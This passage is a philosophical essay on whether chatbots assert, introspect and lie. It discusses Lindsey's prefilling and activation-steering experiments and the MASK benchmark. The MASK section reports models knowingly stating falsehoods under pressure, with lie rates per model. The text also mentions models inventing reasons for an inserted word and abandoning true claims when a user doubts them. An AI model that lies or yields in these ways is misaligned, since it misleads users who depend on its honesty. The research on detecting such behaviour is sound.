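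Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025) bases its objection on the social rules of assertion and sets two requirements. First, the system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are. A model that has only learned to continue text doesn't meet this requirement, though fine-tuning for correctness may give its outputs such a function. Second, the people the system talks to must be able to sanction it for breaking the rules. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanctioning requires that people keep track of the system's credibility, that the system is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for it.

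Fine-tuned models may satisfy all of this except the last part. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. It responds to its loss of credibility, but we haven't punished it, because it has no interests to damage. They think a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, to have interests, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots do.

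This explains why an apology from a chatbot can seem empty even if the chatbot corrects its mistake. It is less clear that every assertion requires the speaker to be vulnerable to sanctions. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still tell a nurse where he hid the money. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he still has other interests, or that he learned to assert things when he did care. But on the second reply, his present vulnerability to sanctions is not what makes his remark an assertion.

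Perhaps someone other than the model makes the assertion. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares speaking machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. This fits some chatbots well. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a passenger about refunds. But when a chatbot explains the tides, it is hard to find anyone who is using it to tell the user about them. Mallory (2023) instead argues, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, that what chatbots say is meaningful only within a game of make-believe.

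Williams and Bayne reject both alternatives. They suggest that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a category they base on how children learn to assert things. A toddler who says "dog" doesn't yet satisfy Grice's conditions or accept a duty to defend her claim, but she is doing more than a parrot does. Unlike a toddler, whose first statements are simple in every respect, a chatbot can defend a claim for an hour, even though it has nothing to lose if the claim is wrong.

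### "Did you mean to say that?"

When a person says the wrong word, we can ask whether she meant to say it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) asked Claude the same question. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

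The model could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an odd response to it. Or it could have used something that it had computed before "bread" appeared, such as a prediction of its own answer. Lindsey tested this by changing the earlier activations and leaving the text alone:

1. He recorded the activations just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference served as a pattern for "bread".
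2. He added this pattern to the activations at the sentence, before the inserted word.
3. He asked again whether the model had meant to say "bread". It now tended to say that it had, and to invent a reason why the word had come to mind.

He ran fifty pairs of sentences and words and counted how often the model disowned the word. The rate fell significantly when he made the change slightly past the model's halfway layer. A pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, so the model was not just responding to any interference. Nor did adding the right pattern after the inserted word. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other Claude models. (The study's success rate of about 20 per cent belongs to another experiment, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice that researchers had added a concept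 to its activations and say what it was.)

The experiment is good evidence that the model's answer depends on its earlier activations as well as on the words in the conversation. It does not establish that the model formed an intention and later remembered it. The model might instead have worked out afresh which word the sentence suggested. That process would also draw on the altered activations, so "bread" would again seem a natural answer. Lindsey accepts that a range of possibilities lies between these two.

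The altered model may be partly right when it says that it meant to say "bread". It might well have said the word on its own, since in a related experiment models often named the added concept when asked what word they were thinking about. But Lindsey wrote the word, so the model is wrong to claim that any readiness it had to say "bread" produced it. Similarly, the bank whose clerk paid the landlord by mistake was ready to honour the cheque but had not honoured it.

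Asvin G. and Lindsey later ran a related test on an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it, for example, to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. Next, they replaced the stored activations for the user's request with activations from a different request, to describe haggis. Before the replacement, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five subject areas where it reliably detected short prefills. Afterwards, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of these areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. When nobody had prefilled anything, the same replacement could make the model disown an answer it had chosen freely. This happened in all eight areas they tried, though in some only when they replaced the activations at particular points.

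The replacement worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model seems to compare the answer with the stored request when it gives the verdict, rather than rely on a record made while answering. This would not have troubled Wittgenstein, since the teacher in his example kept no record of having meant 1002. But it means that asking about the state helps to produce it, as with Mary's belief about her height.

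Lindsey worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication. Independent groups have mostly repeated the experiment testing whether models notice added concepts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models often detected an added concept, with no false alarms in control trials, but frequently named the wrong one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found traces of detection in the middle layers of a Qwen model, but these weakened before they could affect its answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect the change, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to something irregular.

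The same doubt applies to the inserted word. A model might disown "bread" just because it was improbable, but a speaker can intend an improbable word, as a comedian does when choosing one that nobody expects. Conversely, if Lindsey had inserted the word Claude was about to produce, Claude would presumably have accepted it as its own, and there would have been no mismatch to detect.

### Lies and standing beliefs

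A model that correctly says it meant a statement may still have been lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as stating something that differs from what one believes, intending that someone accept it as true. A model that gives the wrong poverty rate is therefore mistaken if it believes its answer, but lying if it knows the correct rate and intends the wrong one to be believed.

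MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a matter of fact such as the American poverty rate in 2020. For each one, the researchers do the following:

1. They give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to say something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. In separate prompts they ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions.
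3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits the model to. If the neutral answers agree with one another but conflict with the statement under pressure, the example counts as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has "no belief" and cannot have lied.

In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Many answers were evasive, so no model in the main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4 per cent. These models are now old, so the percentages don't show how honest the latest ones are.

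The definition requires a standing belief because the model states its belief in one conversation and contradicts it in another. Calling the press statement a lie assumes that the instance writing it also had the belief, although nobody asked that instance. The researchers try to ensure that it did by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence, which might change its belief. But a model's weights can support different beliefs in different contexts, as with the museum's opening time. In one of the six types of example, the prompt supplies the facts. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), that type has no neutral questions, so the researchers assume the belief without testing it.

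Five questions also test belief less thoroughly than the sixteen that Smolin and Wilder used, and MASK does not check whether the model acts on its answers. A larger problem is that the belief may play no part in producing the statement. Just as Ben may have driven towards the closed bridge out of habit, a model might write a false figure because press statements of that kind usually contain one, without using the true figure. MASK would count this as a lie. Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately.

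After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, the researchers removed the pressure and asked whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6 per cent of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest, so the model could usually recognise a false statement once it was out of the role. But this doesn't show that it knew the statement was false when it made it. Someone rereading a careless letter can also recognise a false statement that she didn't know was false when she wrote it.

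A better test would vary the true poverty rate given in the context while keeping the pressure to report a low one the same. A liar has to keep track of the truth to depart from it, and will tell the truth when it suits her. If the model reports the rate accurately whenever it is low and understates it only when it is high, then the true figure is influencing what it says. If it writes the same low number every time, it may be ignoring the true figure, which is still a fault but is not clearly lying.

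### Disowning a word and standing by one

Success in one of these experiments is weak evidence of how a model would do in the other. Claude may correctly disown "bread" and, in the same conversation, give up a true statement about the tides as soon as the user doubts it. It would then have identified its own words correctly but have little readiness to stand by them. The inserted-word experiment concerns a single word, "bread", which makes no claim on its own and so can't be defended or retracted.

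A model may also be disposed to stand by a word that it did not choose. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of France and inserts "Paris" as its answer. The model will probably say that it meant this, which is false because the researcher chose the word. Yet it may defend the answer against every objection, use it when planning a journey, and give it again in any other conversation. On Grice's account, the model meant nothing by the word when it appeared, because no intention of the model's produced it. But people can commit themselves to words they did not choose. A minister who signs a letter her secretary wrote is answerable for its contents, and she also means them if she has read the letter and agrees with it.
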